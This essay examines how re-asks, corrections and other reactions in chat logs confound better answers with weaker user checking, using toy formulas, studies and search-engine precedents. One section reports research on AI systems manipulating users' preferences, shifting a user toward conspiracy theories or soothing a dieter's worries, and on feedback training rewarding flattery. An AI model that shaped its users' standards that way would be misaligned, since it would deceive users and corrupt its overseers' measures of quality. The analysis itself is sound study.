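# Follow-up questions, repeated requests and corrections in chat logs: what they show about users' standards

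## What a chat log shows of users' reactions

The companies that run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude keep chat logs, which are records of each exchange with a user. Companies and researchers read these logs for signs of how good the answers were. A user who writes "no, that's wrong" probably got a bad answer, and one who asks for the same thing three times probably hasn't received it. Such reactions are easy to collect and come from people doing their own work, so they are an attractive measure of quality. A drop in these reactions is harder to interpret, because the assistant may have improved, or its users may have stopped looking closely, come to expect less, or given up complaining.

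### What the log holds and what it lacks

Every chat log holds the text of the messages and their order, but the other contents depend on who kept the log. A company's own log can tie messages to an account and record button presses, such as a thumbs-down or a request for a new answer. Public logs usually hold less. The best known, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), contains about a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each conversation comes with times, the user's country and state, some browser details and a hashed IP address (the number of the internet connection, scrambled so that nobody can read the original). Visitors needed no account, so the reported total of about 205,000 users is a count of addresses. Some addresses changed in the middle of a conversation, and Zhao and colleagues had to use the text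 and browser details to rejoin the pieces.

Many people can also share one address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of assistants changes over time, used a later and larger WildChat release and excluded addresses that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations. The paper still advises caution about any result for individual users.

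LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection, comes from a demonstration site where visitors choose a model from a list. According to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, its release has no timestamps or user identifiers, so researchers can't use it to find out whether a person came back ten minutes later with the same request, or whether complaints fell from one month to the next. They can roughly check both with WildChat, but its users gave no ratings. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of response times that used WildChat, therefore had reply times to the second but no ratings to compare them with.

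No log of either kind records the user's goal, what the user thought of the answer, or what the user did with it afterwards. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which describes a method for fitting a model to a particular user, treats satisfaction as a quantity that exists only in the user's judgement and that no outsider can observe. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 participants to chat with an assistant about tasks of their own choosing and to write notes, hidden from the assistant, on why they sent each message and how they took each answer. The notes contained 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages from the same conversations. Three large language models tried to guess the private reactions from the conversation, including the user's next message where there was one. On a scale from 1 (no overlap with the real note) to 5, their guesses averaged 2.54.

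The setting probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because people who must write down a reaction to an answer are likely to find more to react to. Jin and colleagues concede that note-taking can sharpen opinions. Even so, when these participants had put their dissatisfaction into words, they left it out of what they sent more than half the time.

### One conversation and its reactions

Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant for a script that adds up her sales by month, and pastes in the first lines of her sales file. The assistant writes a script that adds them up by week. She replies that she needs one total for each calendar month. This is a *re-ask*, a message that repeats or rephrases a request because the answer did not meet it. The next script groups the sales by month but sums the tax column, and she points out that the price is in column four. This is a *correction*, a message that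 tells the assistant what is wrong in its answer.

The script now seems to work, and she asks for it to show the best sales day of each month as well. This message is a neutral follow-up, since she is carrying on with the job. The script gives the 29th for February 2024. She objects that February has 28 days, but 2024 was a leap year. Her message is still *pushback*, which means any message that disputes or questions an answer, whether or not the user is right. Then she asks for a short note that explains the figures to her accountant, reads it, and presses the button for a new answer to the same message, which is called a *regeneration*. She gives no reason. The note may have been wrong or too stiff, or she may have been curious about a second version.

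Last, she adds up January by hand from her till receipts and finds that the script's total is forty euros short. She fixes the script herself and closes the window. Her sum is an *outside check*, a test of an answer against something other than the chat, and the log doesn't record it. The log ends with the second note to the accountant, as it would if everything had gone well. The missing forty euros are a *silent failure*, in which an answer fails the user but the log contains no complaint about it.

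The five messages she typed after the first are all *follow-ups* in the broad sense, meaning user messages that continue the same request after an answer. In two of them she reports a real fault, in one she reports a fault that does not exist, and in the other two she reports none. A count of complaints in this log would give three. The script also had three faults, but she did not report all of them.

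Researchers define these categories slightly differently. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) uses "follow-up" more narrowly, for messages that build on an answer and so imply that the user has understood and accepted it. Its example is a user who reads the start of a story and asks, "Can you make it longer?" It classes re-asks and corrections as "reformulations" and "repairs". *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) likewise does not count plain follow-ups as feedback. Yet its first example of implied dissatisfaction is a user who asks, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" This seems much like the request for a longer story, since both users want something that the first answer lacked. The requests would differ in whether the user thinks the assistant should have supplied it the first time, which the log does not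 contain.

A user's next message is a weak guide to their reaction. Jin and colleagues found that their participants mostly went on to extend the task, whatever they had privately thought of the last answer.

Some users also give up on a chat and repeat their request in a new one, which makes the old chat look as if they left satisfied. Among WildChat users with more than one session, Shaikh and colleagues found that 10.7 percent of sessions began by repairing or rephrasing an instruction from the previous half hour. Counting such restarts requires released data with timestamps and some proxy for each user's identity.

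### How far two readers agree

The categories have unclear boundaries, so two people who label the same messages will disagree about some of them. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Take two raters who each read 100 user messages and decide which are corrections. Each marks ten, and five of the ten are the same messages. They agree on those five and on the 85 messages that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 90 percent. But two raters who each marked ten messages at random would also agree most of the time. Both would mark a given message with probability 0.1 × 0.1, and neither would mark it with probability 0.9 × 0.9, which makes 0.82 together. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

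(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two raters agreed on 90 percent of the messages overall, but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them marked as a correction. Each rater counted ten corrections, so their totals match even though half of the messages each one marked were not marked by the other.

Actual agreement figures are mostly higher than this. Liu and colleagues reached 0.70 on whether a message contains feedback, 0.74 on whether feedback is positive, negative or absent, and 0.60 when they split negative feedback into four types. Shaikh and colleagues averaged 0.71, but only after the raters had discussed their disagreements and labelled again. Most of the early disagreements were about whether a message was a request for clarification or a follow-up.

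Two raters can agree and both be wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had two language models judge whether conversations had failed. When the models worked from the transcripts, they agreed on 86 percent of cases, with a kappa of only 0.62. When both worked instead from one shared summary of warning signs, agreement rose to 94 percent and kappa to 0.84. Some of that gain may have come from the summary making failures clearer. But two models that read the same summary will also share any errors in it, which raises kappa too.

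### Scrutiny and standard

A user's *scrutiny* and *standard* determine whether they complain about a flawed answer. Scrutiny is how often and how carefully the user examines answers. The standard is the quality the user requires before accepting an answer.

Two programmers who sent clumsy code back to the assistant a year ago may both have stopped for different reasons, and their logs would look the same on this point. One might now paste in the assistant's code without reading it. The other might read every line, see that the assistant has copied the same twenty lines into three places, and accept the code because it runs.

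A fall in corrections doesn't show whether users have lowered their standards or are checking less, so the conclusion that users "accept more" is ambiguous. One programmer may miss repeated lines because he no longer reads the code, though he would object if someone showed them to him. Another may see the same lines and not mind. That lower standard can be sensible, for instance when the code is for a single afternoon's use. If the assistant writes code that deletes customer records, the second programmer will probably catch it and the first will not.

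### Four explanations for a fall

Suppose, then, that re-asks, corrections and other pushback become rarer on some service. The pleasant explanation is better answers, and there is good reason to take it seriously. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message requests from WildChat and had four newer models answer them again. The failure rate dropped substantially. (They also report that most of the remaining failures were still "invisible", meaning that the user gave no sign of a problem. That second result carries little weight here, since a replayed request has no user to complain.)

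Complaints can fall because users scrutinise answers less, even if the answers have not improved. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to rate how skilfully WildChat users worked with the assistant. Signs of failure appeared in 64 percent of the most skilled users' conversations, against 24 percent for the least skilled. But 59 percent of the most skilled users' failures were visible in what they wrote, against 12 percent for the least skilled. A service could therefore see complaints drop because its careful users became less careful, or because less careful users joined. The size of the contrast may be exaggerated, because the model rated skill from the same transcripts and counted persistent refining as skill and passive acceptance as the lack of it. Part of the link between skill and visible failure was therefore built into the ratings.

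Lower standards are the hardest of the four to find in a log, because a user who settles for a mediocre answer says thank you or says nothing. The scoring instructions in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a project on a small model that learns from its users' reactions, group settling with silence and moving on as reactions that give no clear verdict. That is honest, but such a scorer would record a gradual decline in standards as missing data.

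The remaining possibility is that users still notice the faults but no longer report them. The private notes that Jin and colleagues collected are the best evidence that people do this, though a single round of notes cannot show whether they do it more than they used to. In 100,000 WildChat conversations, Potts and Sudhof counted 62,557 with some failure, and in 79 percent of those the user gave no overt sign of it. Some of these users must have believed a wrong answer and others must have seen the problem and left, but the count does not separate the two groups. Also, 63 percent of the conversations had only one user message, so the log could not show a reaction. Among longer conversations with a failure, the share with no overt sign falls to half.

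Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations from one week with Claude, the company's AI model. When Claude had produced a finished item, such as a document or a piece of code, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Anthropic gives several possible explanations. Polished work may make users less critical, precision may matter less for such tasks, or users may be checking the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Anthropic cannot tell from the chats which of these explanations is right. Of the 24 behaviours in its framework for competent AI use, 13 happen outside the chat, where the logs do not record them.

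The share of answers that users correct in a chat log depends on both how often answers are wrong and how often users notice and say so. A count of corrections does not separate the two.

### When the system learns from the reactions

The ambiguity becomes more serious when developers use reactions to train the assistant as well as to grade it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes one such method, in which a model adjusts its behaviour solely from how a user responds to its earlier answers, with no ratings. A system trained to draw fewer complaints can score better by improving its answers or by making its users easier to satisfy, even if nobody intends the latter. If people check answers less when they look confident and tidy, training will favour answers that look that way.

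*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the general problem that a system can change the standards by which a person judges it. Standard training methods assume that these standards, represented by a reward function, are fixed. In the paper's model, they depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers beliefs, emotions and preferences, and which the system's actions can change. A system that learns from reactions as they arrive then maximises R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + R(θ₃) and so on, where the person at each step judges that step. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one he sees gives the system a reward of −100, but it also changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. The system's total reward is zero after two steps, and from the third it is higher than if the system had left Bob alone. In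 another example, closer to everyday use, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant, trained for her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than nagging does. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

These toy cases prove only that the incentive can exist, not that any assistant on the market has taught its users to expect less. Carroll and colleagues do see a related problem in ordinary training from human feedback, where people compare answers after reading them and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. An answer can win such a comparison by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving out something inconvenient.

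Changing how far ahead the system looks is not a simple fix either. A system that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, because the first step lowers its reward by 100. But it would also favour clickbait, which pleases users at first and disappoints them later, so looking further ahead helps there. Errors that users fail to check and then suffer from might likewise lower an assistant's reward eventually, provided that users trace the damage back to the assistant and return to complain.

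## Why better answers and weaker checking look the same

Corrections can become rarer because answers improve, or because users check less, lower their standards or leave faults unreported. The worked examples use invented numbers to show how little the count of corrections can reveal about the cause.

### Four factors behind one rate

Let e be the share of answers that are faulty by some fixed yardstick, and k the chance that the user examines a faulty answer. Let d be the chance that a user who examines it notices the fault, and v the chance that a user who notices it reports it in the chat. The visible correction rate, meaning the share of answers that draw a correction in the log, is then

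e × k × d × v

Suppose that e is 0.20, k is 0.60, d is 0.70 and v is 0.50. Of 1,000 answers, 200 are faulty. Users examine 120 of those, notice the fault in 84 and report it in 42, so the visible correction rate is 4.2 percent. The faults that nobody catches make up e × (1 − k × d) of all answers, which is 11.6 percent. Halving any one factor halves the visible rate, but the uncaught faults go in different directions:

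| What changes | Visible correction rate | Uncaught faults |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2% | 11.6% |
| Half as many faulty answers (e = 0.10) | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Users examine half as often (k = 0.30) | 2.1% | 15.8% |
| Users report half as often (v = 0.25) | 2.1% | 11.6% |

If a company's correction rate drops from 4.2 to 2.1 percent, the number of faults its users miss may therefore have halved or risen by more than a third. The drop can also have several causes at once. If e, k and v each fall by a fifth, the rate falls by nearly half.

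The same split helps distinguish among the failures that Potts and Sudhof call invisible. In the invented example, these are 158 of the 200 faulty answers: 80 that users never examined, 36 that they examined without seeing the fault, and 42 where they saw the fault but said nothing. The instructions for the labelling model describe such a user as leaving with a false sense of success. That is true for the 116 answers where the user missed the fault, but not for the 42 where the user saw it. Potts and Sudhof also have a "mixed" label for conversations in which the user catches one problem and misses another. The formula can't represent these cases because it treats each answer as either sound or faulty.

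The argument matters more if k and d change, and there is some evidence that they do. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, a 2026 study of people who planned multi-step AI workflows with a language model's help, found that participants often checked intermediate results early in a session but checked less in the second half, as they hurried to finish. Tired or rushed participants often accepted results without checking them. Participants' trust averaged 5.5 on a 7-point scale during the task, against 3.6 for language models in general beforehand, but the rise is hard to interpret because the two figures concern different things. The drop in checking is stronger evidence because it happened within one session.

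Users also start with different values of k. In a question-answering experiment, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave participants both a chatbot and web search. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on views they already held, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked regardless of context, while others trusted the chatbot by default. A service's average k can therefore fall simply because its new users are more trusting, which is a composition effect. The experiment is also relevant to d. Participants who consulted other AI systems tended to be more accurate, but those who used traditional web search did not, so a user can check an answer and still miss the fault.

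A change to the assistant can alter e and k together. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for reviewing research literature, argues that fluent, confident and well-organised output makes a system pleasant to use but can also make checking feel less necessary. After a short trial, 22 of its 63 participants said they were willing to accept the system's summaries and reports without further checks, though the study did not test whether the polished output caused this. If the argument is right, an update that improves only the prose would lower the correction rate without removing any faults.

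Checking doesn't necessarily fall as trust rises. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that the usual theory comes from settings where a person accepts or overrides a single recommendation and often can't check it in time. A chatbot user can look up a fact, ask for a new answer or ask for the reasoning within seconds, and may do so out of habit, however much they trust the system. For such users, k could stay level while e falls, and a drop in corrections would then reflect better answers.

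### Complaints about good answers

Users also object to answers that are right, like the shop owner who insisted that February 2024 had 28 days. Let f be the chance that a user who examines a sound answer believes they have found a fault. If they report imagined faults as readily as real ones, the log will contain

(e × k × d × v) + ((1 − e) × k × f × v)

With f at 0.05, the second part adds 1.2 points to the original 4.2, for a total of 5.4 percent. Halving e now lowers the total to about 3.5 percent, because there are more sound answers for users to object to, while halving k lowers it to 2.7 percent. Someone who has only the total still can't tell whether e or k fell, since cutting k by a little over a third would also give 3.5 percent.

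The share of complaints that are mistaken is more useful. It starts at 22 percent and rises to 39 percent when the answers improve, but stays at 22 percent when users examine less, because k multiplies mistaken and valid complaints equally. If experts judged who was right about the disputed answers, a growing share of mistaken complaints would suggest better answers. This inference holds only if d and f stay constant. Users who skim may miss more real faults and also misread more good answers, which would raise the mistaken share even if the answers had not improved.

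Liu and colleagues considered two causes of negative feedback other than poor output: badly written requests and the model's refusals. A user who asks for "last month's sales", meaning the last thirty days, may correct an answer that followed the wording exactly. The experts would have to decide whether such borderline cases count as faults, and apply the same rule every year.

### Standards as a threshold

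The four-factor formula sorts answers into sound and faulty, but much of what users object to is a matter of degree. A summary can be a bit long, or a letter slightly stiff. For these cases, suppose that the quality of answers follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that users object to any answer below a threshold, which is their standard. The share of answers they object to is then

Φ((t − μ) / σ)

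where t is the threshold, μ the average quality, σ the standard deviation (how widely quality varies), and Φ the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

If answer quality averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, and users object to anything below 61.6, they will object to 20 percent of answers. That share falls to 10 percent if average quality rises by 4.4 points (0.44 standard deviations), or if quality stays the same and the threshold drops by 4.4 points. From the log, a reader can work out only the distance between average quality and the threshold, measured in standard deviations.

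The two cases differ a good deal for users. The answers they accept average 73.5 points at the start, about 76 after the improvement in quality, and about 72 after the drop in standards. Objections could also fall to 10 percent with the average quality and the threshold unchanged, if the standard deviation of quality shrank from 10 to about 6.6. The assistant would then produce fewer bad answers and fewer excellent ones.

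In the same model, if answer quality and users' standards both rise by ten points, the objection rate stays the same. A company that looks only at the log would wrongly conclude that its product hadn't improved.

In the four-factor formula, a lower standard mainly lowers v, because the user sees the shortcoming, decides it doesn't matter and says nothing. But v also falls when users still mind the shortcoming and no longer think complaining is worth the effort, so even measuring v directly would not show that users had lowered their standards.

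### When checking less is the right choice

So far a fall in k has looked like a lapse, but checking takes time, and past some point it costs more than it saves. A user should check an answer only if

chance of a fault × chance of noticing it × loss if it slips through > cost of checking

Suppose the shop owner loses 50 minutes if she finds an error in her monthly totals later, a check takes 2 minutes, and she catches 70 percent of errors when she checks. The break-even error rate is 2 / (0.7 × 50), or 5.7 percent. She should check only if the error rate is higher than that.

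If the assistant's error rate falls from 8 percent to 5, she rightly stops checking. At 8 percent, she checked every answer and caught most of the faults, leaving an uncaught one in 2.4 percent of answers. At 5 percent, she catches none, so about twice as many errors end up in her books. She is still better off, because checks and errors together now take an average of 2.5 minutes per answer, down from 3.2. But her corrections have dropped to zero, which greatly overstates the improvement.

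Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, derive a more general version of the rule. A worker in their model chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort s to put into checking the result. The net gain from checking is

(1 − p_a) × ((b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w) × φ(s) − C_v(s)

Here 1 − p_a is the chance that the AI fails, φ(s) is the chance that effort s reveals the failure, and C_v(s) is the cost of that effort. The middle term is the value of catching an error: the worker's gain from success (b) plus the loss from failure (ℓ), multiplied by the chance p_w that the worker's own attempt succeeds, minus the cost C_w of redoing the task. The shop owner's 50 minutes correspond to this term, so they should already account for the time she needs to fix a mistake.

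In this model, some workers do best by not checking, even though none of them are lazy or overconfident. That can be bad for their employer, who often loses more from a failure than the worker does. If the shop owner loses only 10 of the 50 minutes and her accountant loses the rest, her break-even error rate rises to 29 percent. With an error rate of 20 percent, she would skip a two-minute check that saves the two of them seven minutes on average. Huang and colleagues show that a more capable AI can make this worse, because people who are poor at spotting its errors may be tempted to hand over work that they used to do better themselves.

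Researchers who study pilots and plant operators call checking too little "complacency." Moray and Inagaki (2000), who studied how people supervise automated systems, held that complacency can be judged only against an optimal rate of checking, so someone who checks at that rate and still misses a fault is unlucky rather than complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes their warning that the label blames the operator for what may be poor system design. The definitions collected in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on the subject, also generally require that a person monitors less than some norm and that this leads to failures.

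Comparing people's monitoring with the best possible strategy can change whether they seem complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulator where one of several tasks was automated, and applied it to data from an earlier experiment. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it inefficiently at first but improved with time, which didn't fit the idea that they had grown complacent. The best strategy in this model didn't depend on how reliable the automation was, whereas the error rate is central to the break-even rule. What counts as the best strategy therefore depends on how a researcher describes the task and the downsides of each option.

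Checking also depends on what else the person has to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For a busy shop owner, a two-minute check might displace five minutes of other work, which would put her break-even rate at 14 percent. A chat log doesn't record how much work a check displaces or how much damage an error would do, so it can't show whether she checks less than she should.

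### After checking stops

The weakness of the break-even rule is that users need to know the error rate to apply it, but they learn that rate largely by checking. Suppose the shop owner stopped checking when the rate was 5 percent, and months later an update or a move to harder tasks raises it to 20 percent. She now loses 10 minutes per answer to errors on average, and checking every answer would bring that down to 5. But with k at zero, the visible correction rate is zero whatever e is. The company sees no change in her log, and she has no reason to start checking again until she notices some damage. She would notice crashing code at once, but a wrong total could sit in the accounts for a year.

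A few remaining checks are of limited help. If users still examine 2 percent of faulty answers, with d and v as before, the log holds 35 corrections per 100,000 answers when the error rate is 5 percent and 140 when it is 20 percent. A large company could detect that rise, but if k falls from 2 percent to half a percent over the same period, the count stays at 35. An individual would find it harder to detect a rise in errors. If the shop owner spot-checks one answer in twenty after the errors have returned, she will go through 143 answers on average before she notices a fault, and will have missed about 28 other faulty answers by then.

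People can also mistake an absence of trouble for evidence of safety. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss on a British railway, when a team of track workers walked back from a job while trains were still running. They had done the same earlier that day without incident, so they assumed it would be fine after lunch.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated a similar process spreading through a group. The 400 simulated users repeatedly choose to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it. Those who check learn how good the answer was, while those who don't get a weaker signal that is biased toward optimism. Unchecked use also becomes more attractive to each user when more of their neighbours have just done it. When Biswas raised this social pull from zero to its highest setting, the share of choices that involved checking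 fell from 29 percent to 0.2 percent. With d and v constant, corrections from these users would have dropped by about 99 percent, even though the quality of the AI stayed the same.

Biswas assumes the social pull in the simulation and offers the results as hypotheses to test. Two of them concern measures companies might try. At a medium level of social pull, making checks much easier raised checking only from 4 percent to 12 percent, while prominently displaying other people's checks raised it to 100 percent. Checking also declined gradually, whereas a simplified version of the mathematics predicts a sudden collapse. Biswas notes that a gradual decline is harder to notice.

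Economic theory suggests that even a perfectly rational user can end up never checking an assistant's answers. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) analyses someone who can buy information about a situation that keeps changing. Under some conditions, there is a range of starting beliefs, called a trap region, from which the best plan is never to buy any information. If the same person starts with a belief outside that range, they keep buying information from time to time forever. Two users with the same assistant, for whom checking takes the same effort, could therefore behave differently for years because they started with different beliefs, and only one of them would ever leave corrections in a log.

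### Could several signals settle it?

Companies can also count thumbs-down clicks, regenerations and abandoned chats, and combining these with corrections can help explain a drop in corrections, up to a point. If typed corrections halve while thumbs-down clicks hold steady, the drop probably reflects a change in how users complain rather than in the quality of the answers.

When all the signals fall together, however, better answers and weaker checking again look the same. To click thumbs-down on a fault, as to correct it, a user must first examine the answer and notice the fault. The rates are e × k × d × v₁ for corrections, e × k × d × v₂ for clicks, and so on. Each new complaint signal adds its own unknown reporting rate and contains the same product e × k × d, so adding more of them cannot separate that product into its factors.

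Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count animals. If a survey finds fewer deer, there may be fewer deer or the surveyors may have missed more of them. *Nc-mixture occupancy model* (2023) explains that the standard model for such surveys can't separate abundance from the chance of detection, and that later models do so by using repeated visits to the same site. *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring*, which is about counting poachers' snares, says that one common version of these models assumes that the number of snares doesn't change between visits, that detections are independent of each other, and that all snares at a site are equally easy to find.

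Chat logs rarely contain repeated, independent checks of the same answer. Usually one person reads an answer once. A regeneration produces a different answer, so it doesn't provide a second check of the first, and a user who misread a column the first time will probably misread it again. Even with good surveys, *Repeatability of wildlife surveys for estimating abundance* could not separate the chance of detecting an animal from the chance that it was there to be seen. Similarly, when a user doesn't mention a fault, a chat log may not show whether they read carefully and missed it or never read the answer.

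Signs of checking are more promising than other kinds of complaint because they are more direct evidence about k. Users sometimes ask for a source or the reasoning behind an answer, and a company can measure how long they take to reply. If these signs hold steady while corrections fall, better answers become the more likely explanation. The signs are still ambiguous. People also reply faster when answers are shorter or clearer, and someone who starts running the code on their own machine will appear to check less.

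The most useful addition is a direct measurement of e. Experts would grade a random sample of answers from two dates by the same standard, including answers that nobody complained about. If the correction rate fell from 4.2 to 2.1 percent and the graders find that the share of faulty answers fell from 20 to 10 percent, the change in e accounts for the whole drop. If they find 20 percent both times, users must be correcting a smaller share of the faulty answers. Around 200 graded answers from each date would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart.

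Graders miss faults too, but researchers can have more than one grader check the same answers, and chat logs lack such repeated checks. Suppose one grader finds 40 faulty answers in a pile and another, working separately, finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second grader found half of the faulty answers on the first one's list, so the second grader's 30 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 60. If both graders tend to overlook the same subtle errors, the true number is higher.

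To measure k, researchers need to see what users do outside the chat, for example through screen recordings or a record of which sources they open. To measure d, they can plant mistakes in answers and see who notices them, but they also need to know who read the answer. Otherwise, they will measure k × d.

Where the right answers are known, researchers can also use accuracy scores to estimate how often a person catches an AI's errors. Huang and colleagues did this for one clinician who read chest X-rays. The clinician alone was fully right in 44.7 percent of 38 cases, the AI alone in 36.8 percent, and the clinician with the AI's output in 39.5 percent. Having the AI's output cut the clinician's time by about a third. They calculate that the clinician caught only 9 percent of the AI's errors. The estimate is fragile, because the gap between 36.8 and 39.5 percent is a single case. They also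 assume that the clinician never overrules the AI when it is right. Any such mistakes would have lowered the joint score and made the clinician look worse at catching errors than they were.

To estimate v, researchers have to learn what users noticed but didn't mention. Jin and colleagues came close by comparing messages with hidden notes. Their comparison would put v near 0.45 if all the dissatisfaction had concerned real faults and every complaint in the messages had also appeared in the notes. Researchers need a separate test for standards, in which users judge the same set of answers on two dates. If users accept more of the answers the second time, better answers cannot be the reason, but researchers must still check that users read them as closely as before.

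## Search engines: missing clicks and repeated queries

Web search companies faced this problem well before today's chat assistants existed. Their logs record people's queries, the results shown and the clicks on them, and engineers searched these records for signs of satisfaction. At first, they counted a click on a result as success and a search that ended without one, known as an abandoned query, as failure.

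The rule became less reliable as results pages began to answer more queries directly. Someone who types "weather New York" and reads the forecast at the top of the page has no reason to click on anything.

### Searches that end without a click

Three Google researchers, Li, Huffman and Tokuda, named this outcome in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009). A good abandonment is an abandoned query where the results page met the user's need. To estimate how common it was, they randomly sampled queries from one week of Google's logs in autumn 2008: 400 phone queries and 400 computer queries each from the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each type from China. A query counted as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours.

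The logs did not contain what the users had wanted, so the researchers had to guess. They looked at the query alone and asked whether an ideal results page could have answered it. The fare for a taxi from LaGuardia airport passed this test. "Free ringtones" failed, because the user presumably wanted a download. Counting the doubtful cases as well, this gave an upper limit on good abandonment:

| Share of abandoned queries that a results page could have answered | Phone | Computer |
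|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

The researchers then looked at the pages Google had returned, which clearly or possibly met the need in 70 percent of the answerable cases on phones and 56 percent on computers. This means that about 36 percent of abandoned phone queries and 14 percent of abandoned computer queries in the United States were likely successes, according to Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*.

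Phone users asked simpler questions than computer users, perhaps because opening a web page on a phone in 2008 was slow. In China, weather made up 18 percent of the answerable queries on phones and less than 1 percent of those on computers. Phone users did not get better results, so the difference in questions probably explains much of the gap between devices.

Chinese phone users also abandoned very few searches for local businesses. Such searches made up under 3 percent of the answerable queries on phones, compared with 26 percent on computers, and the results were often poor. Li and colleagues suggest that phone users may have given up on the kinds of search that had failed them before, which would explain why these failures were rare in the log.

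The researchers based their estimates on their interpretation of a few typed words, and they describe how it can go wrong. One of them was watching a basketball game and searched for "iupui", the initials of one of the teams, to find out the university's name. He saw it on the results page and put his phone away. The researchers would have classed this search as an attempt to reach the university's website, which a results page can't satisfy.

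### Asking people why they left

Diriye and colleagues (2012), in *Leaving So Soon?*, asked people why they abandoned searches, using both a survey about past searches and questions at the moment of abandonment. Satisfaction was a common reason, but about one abandonment in five had nothing to do with satisfaction or dissatisfaction, as might happen when a person's train arrives halfway through a search. Classifying every abandoned search as good or bad would therefore misdescribe about a fifth of them.

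Guo, White and colleagues (2011), in *Why Searchers Switch*, studied people who changed search engines in the middle of a session. They had 216 Microsoft employees install a browser add-on that showed a short questionnaire at each switch between Google, Yahoo and Bing. Over four weeks it recorded 1,004 switches. Participants attributed only 26 percent of them to dissatisfaction and 8 percent to wanting to verify something or find wider coverage. Another 22 percent were unintentional, and in 20 percent participants were returning to their usual engine. When participants entered exactly the same query in the second engine, dissatisfaction accounted for 50 percent of switches and verification or coverage for 20 percent.

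An earlier survey asked 488 people to remember why they had switched search engines, and 57 percent of the answers involved dissatisfaction. That survey offered more ways to express dissatisfaction, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Guo and colleagues suspect that people asked about the past mainly recall the times they repeated a search on another engine.

Questioning people as they leave avoids that memory error, but they can refuse to answer. Participants dismissed the questionnaire in 45 percent of switches. The rate was 60 percent when the new query shared no words with the old one and 27 percent when they repeated the query. The answers therefore come disproportionately from people who were still working on the same search.

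### The next query as evidence

Companies cannot interrupt every user with questions, so researchers looked for better evidence in the logs. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) used the user's next query for this. The paper calls that query a reformulation if the user modified the previous one in the hope of better results, which makes it the search equivalent of a repeated request in a chat.

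In one example, a user searches for "greenfield, mn accident", opens an article and stays on it for 36 seconds. Researchers commonly treat a click as a success if the user stays for at least 30 seconds. But this user then searches for "woman dies in a fatal accident in greenfield, minnesota". The article was about an accident in 2010, and the user was probably looking for one from 2012, the day before the search.

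The simplest version of the method treats two similar queries within five minutes as a sign that the first one failed. But a user who searches for "weather in new york city" and then "hotels in new york city" has moved on to something else, even though the queries share four words out of five. Hassan and colleagues therefore also compared queries by phrase, counting "new york city" once, and trained a model on these comparisons, the time between queries and the overlap in results.

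They tested it on about 6,000 pairs of successive queries. At least three judges reviewed each session and decided whether the first query's results had satisfied the user.

| What counts as a satisfied query | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user clicked on something | 38.9% |
| The user clicked and stayed more than 50 seconds | 60.6% |
| The next query was not a reformulation | 79.2% |
| A trained model that used both clicks and the next query | 84.2% |

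Counting any click as success was less accurate than a coin toss. The reported error rates imply that roughly 60 percent of the test queries were failures, so labeling every query a failure would have been as accurate as the 50-second rule.

The reformulation method was right 98 percent of the time when it labeled a query a failure, but only 65 percent of the time when it labeled one a success. It missed nearly a third of the failures. A repeated request was therefore strong evidence that the first answer had failed, but the lack of one was only weak evidence that the answer had worked.

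These scores are probably somewhat too high. The judges saw the next query when they decided whether the user had been satisfied, so their labels partly depend on the same behaviour that the model used to predict them. The test also covers only queries that were followed by another query, and in a week of logs a third were not.

In another dataset from the same paper, 218 users rated their own searches, which avoids the problem with judges. They reported success in 90 percent of the tasks where they typed one query and 71 percent of those where they typed five. Longer searches failed more often, but most still succeeded. Of the 1,025 failed tasks with up to five queries, 521 had only one, so a log would contain no second query for about half of these failures.

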